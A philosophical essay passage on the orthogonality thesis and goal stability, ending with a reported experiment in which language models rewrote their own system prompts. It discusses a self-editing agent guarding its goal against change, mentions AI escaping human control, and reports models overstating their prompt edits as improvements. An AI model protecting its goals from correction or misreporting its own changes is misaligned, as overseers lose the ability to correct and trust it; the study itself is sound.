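Arbital defends a stronger version, on which strange goals do not make an agent less capable. If aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably plan just as well. Arbital concedes that the thesis would be in doubt if such an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept wanting paperclips. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, extends his point about possible minds to preferences, arguing that for any mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a heap of paperclips, a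 slightly different one could prefer the reverse. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, argues that the orthogonality thesis is either trivial or implausible. Its defenders agree that a powerful agent would not have circular preferences, so they already exclude some goals. If they exclude every goal that powerful agents cannot have, the thesis is true by definition. If they exclude only the goals currently known to be impossible, they are assuming that nobody will discover further limits. Geraschenko compares arguing from the huge number of possible minds to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers.

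Yudkowsky replied that the number of possible minds was only meant to loosen people's assumptions about what an AI must want. The argument from Gandhi's pill goes further, but it does not support circular preferences. This reply seems fair, because a circular preference is self-defeating, unlike Caligula's cruelty. Time-relative indifference to Tuesdays is partly self-defeating, but the man can fix that by extending the indifference. A limit of the kind Geraschenko has in mind would therefore rule out some forms of indifference to Tuesdays, but not the indifference itself.

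### Whether a better reasoner would see that the goal is pointless

Critics of the thesis who believe in objective moral truths raise a more ambitious objection. They argue that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that a good enough reasoner would notice this and start caring about pain on Tuesdays. They say a mind far more intelligent than any human would likewise realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

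The usual reply is that this argument assumes its conclusion. Parfit's man has no false beliefs, and there is no limit on how clever he may be. If he is irrational, it is because he does not respond to a reason, and he could fail in this way while having every skill that Bostrom calls intelligence. Saying that enough intelligence would make him respond simply denies the thesis. Parfit used the case against theories on which being rational only means acting on a consistent set of desires, and that argument works only if the man is consistent and well informed.

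The best reply to Bostrom's thesis is that great intelligence and a strange goal are unlikely to occur together. He claims only that they can in principle, so a critic can accept his thesis and still think the combination improbable. We can imagine a genius who understands every science but rejects evolution, yet nobody expects to meet one, because people who reason well in general tend to get particular subjects right too. Intelligent agents also learn truths they cannot observe, such as those of mathematics. If there are truths of that kind about what matters, it would be surprising for an agent to master everything else and miss them.

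However, a creationist's mistake conflicts with fossils and with much else he believes, so further inquiry keeps exposing it, whereas a tenselessly indifferent man has no such conflict to discover. The comparison with mathematics is better, but mathematicians can catch an error when it leads to a contradiction. The critics' argument therefore requires that people, and perhaps other minds, can recognise what matters in some way besides noticing incoherence. Parfit thought people could, at least in the case of agony.

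An agent that recognised the truth would still have to be moved by it. The depressed woman in Korsgaard's example believes that she has a reason to act but is not moved. An agent that can edit itself also raises a problem that ordinary people do not. If it foresaw that studying ethics would turn it away from paperclips, then by its present values it should avoid the subject or protect its goal before starting. But it may not foresee this, and a critic could reasonably hope that studying ethics will change its goal before it thinks to protect it.

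Arbital notes that some philosophers define "rational" or "intelligent" so that nothing with pointless aims can qualify, but a machine that could rebuild a solar system to make paperclips would be just as powerful whatever they called it. Müller and a co-author identify the orthogonality thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument that AI might threaten humanity's survival. The other is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Anyone who uses both premises has to mean the same thing by "intelligence" in each. If escaping control takes a broad ability to reason about any subject, skill at planning may not be enough, and the critic can ask again why the agent would not also reason about its own goal.

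### When an agent's understanding changes

In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig challenged the stability argument. Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance, but philosophers generally use the word for the stronger ability to choose one's own goals. He argued that a generally intelligent machine might have this stronger ability, because it could change its final goal as its understanding of the world developed.

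Goals depend on concepts that can turn out to be mistaken. Geraschenko asks about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, the substance early chemists thought burning things gave off. Once the agent learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, its goal ranks every option equally. By the inequality, the agent should still keep the goal, because a tie favours keeping it, but its present values no longer count against adopting another.

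Bostrom suggests in a footnote that an agent with a new picture of the world may translate its old goal into the new terms. But the old goal may not determine which translation is right. Suppose a woman's highest aim is to serve God, and she loses her faith and devotes herself to the poor. She may say that this is what she always cared about, or that she has had to find something new to live for. Her earlier values may not determine which description is correct.

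Totschnig is probably right that intelligence and goals are harder to separate than the stability argument suggests. But an agent whose concepts are sound has no such reason to revise its goal. Gibbard and Parfit stipulated that Caligula and the Tuesday man understand everything relevant to what they want, so neither has anything relevant left to discover. Real agents' understanding of the world is always partly wrong, so their goals are more likely to change in this way.

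In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described another way values might change, which he called value systematisation. An agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone may start with separate objections to lying and theft, decide that both are wrong because they cause unhappiness, and end up as a utilitarian who approves of some lies. Scientists do something similar when they replace several narrow laws with a more general theory.

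This resembles Smith's account of correct deliberation, but Ngo was describing how an agent's values may actually develop. Ngo's description suggests that an agent could easily lose arbitrary exceptions, such as the altruist's one-mile limit or the Tuesday man's indifference, because its values would be simpler without them.

Systematisation seems to conflict with the inequality, because an agent that simplifies its values gives up something it now cares about. If the inequality holds, the person who objected to every lie would not choose to become someone who tells useful ones. The two accounts are compatible if the agent already wants a simple justification for its values more than it wants to keep the exceptions. The change may also happen without a choice like the one Gandhi faces over the pill, if a person gradually comes to think in broader terms. Neither process would change the coherent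 Caligula, because his single aim is already simple.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, reports a small experiment in which language models changed their own system prompts. Before a conversation starts, a system prompt tells the model how to behave in it. Six models from 2024 and 2025 each started with an empty prompt. In each round, a model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it, or declared that no further change was worthwhile. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

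In each run, Stroganov gave a model one of three instructions: to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. He ran each model three times with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs between November 2025 and May 2026. He then used a language model to identify the values expressed in each run's first and last prompts.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Stroganov counted GPT-4o's talk of accuracy and transparency as honesty, since it rarely used the word. Helpfulness fell just short, appearing in only four of GPT-4o's runs. The shared values were present from the first prompt a model wrote. No model adopted deception, power or harm as a value.

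The wording was less stable. Stroganov also searched every adopted prompt for words about honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, the words for at least one of these topics disappeared from one version to the next. Some models were shortening their prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini-3 Pro, when told to make itself happier, invented a series of characters that criticised their predecessors. One character, the Gardener, complained that the tapestry made by another, the Weaver, was dead because it did not grow.

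These findings concern only what the prompts said. A model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt and still deceive people, and Stroganov did not test the models' conduct against any outside standard. He did compare answers from before and after a sample of prompt changes, taken from the runs in which models were trying to improve. For each change, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, under the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced it. Stroganov counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer when the order was swapped.

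| Model | Runs it chose to end, out of 9 | Drafts it rejected | New prompt's answer better | Old prompt's answer better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 71.6% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68.2% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18.1% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 15.8% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 43.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
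| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In one run, which Stroganov had allowed to continue past the limit, GPT-4o rewrote its prompt 101 times and described its changes as great advances. Yet in 20 comparisons it could not reliably tell the new answers from the old. If large changes in a prompt can leave the answers about the same, a stable prompt is weak evidence of stable behaviour.

The models could also edit only a page of instructions, not the trained parameters that chose the edits and produced every draft. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. A model with fixed parameters will probably keep writing similar statements of its values, whether or not it acts on them. No one offered the models a change like Gandhi's pill, one that would plainly go against their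 stated values.

The comparisons do bear on one premise of the stability argument, that an agent can foresee a change's effects. GPT-5.1 had adopted each new prompt as an improvement, but by the standards of its old prompt, its new answers were worse in eight comparisons and better in three. The sample is small, and the comparisons measured the quality of answers rather than values. But none of the 631 notes and explanations from these runs mentioned that a difference in a single test conversation might be due to chance. An agent as determined as Gandhi to keep its values could still lose them through a series of changes whose effects it had misjudged.
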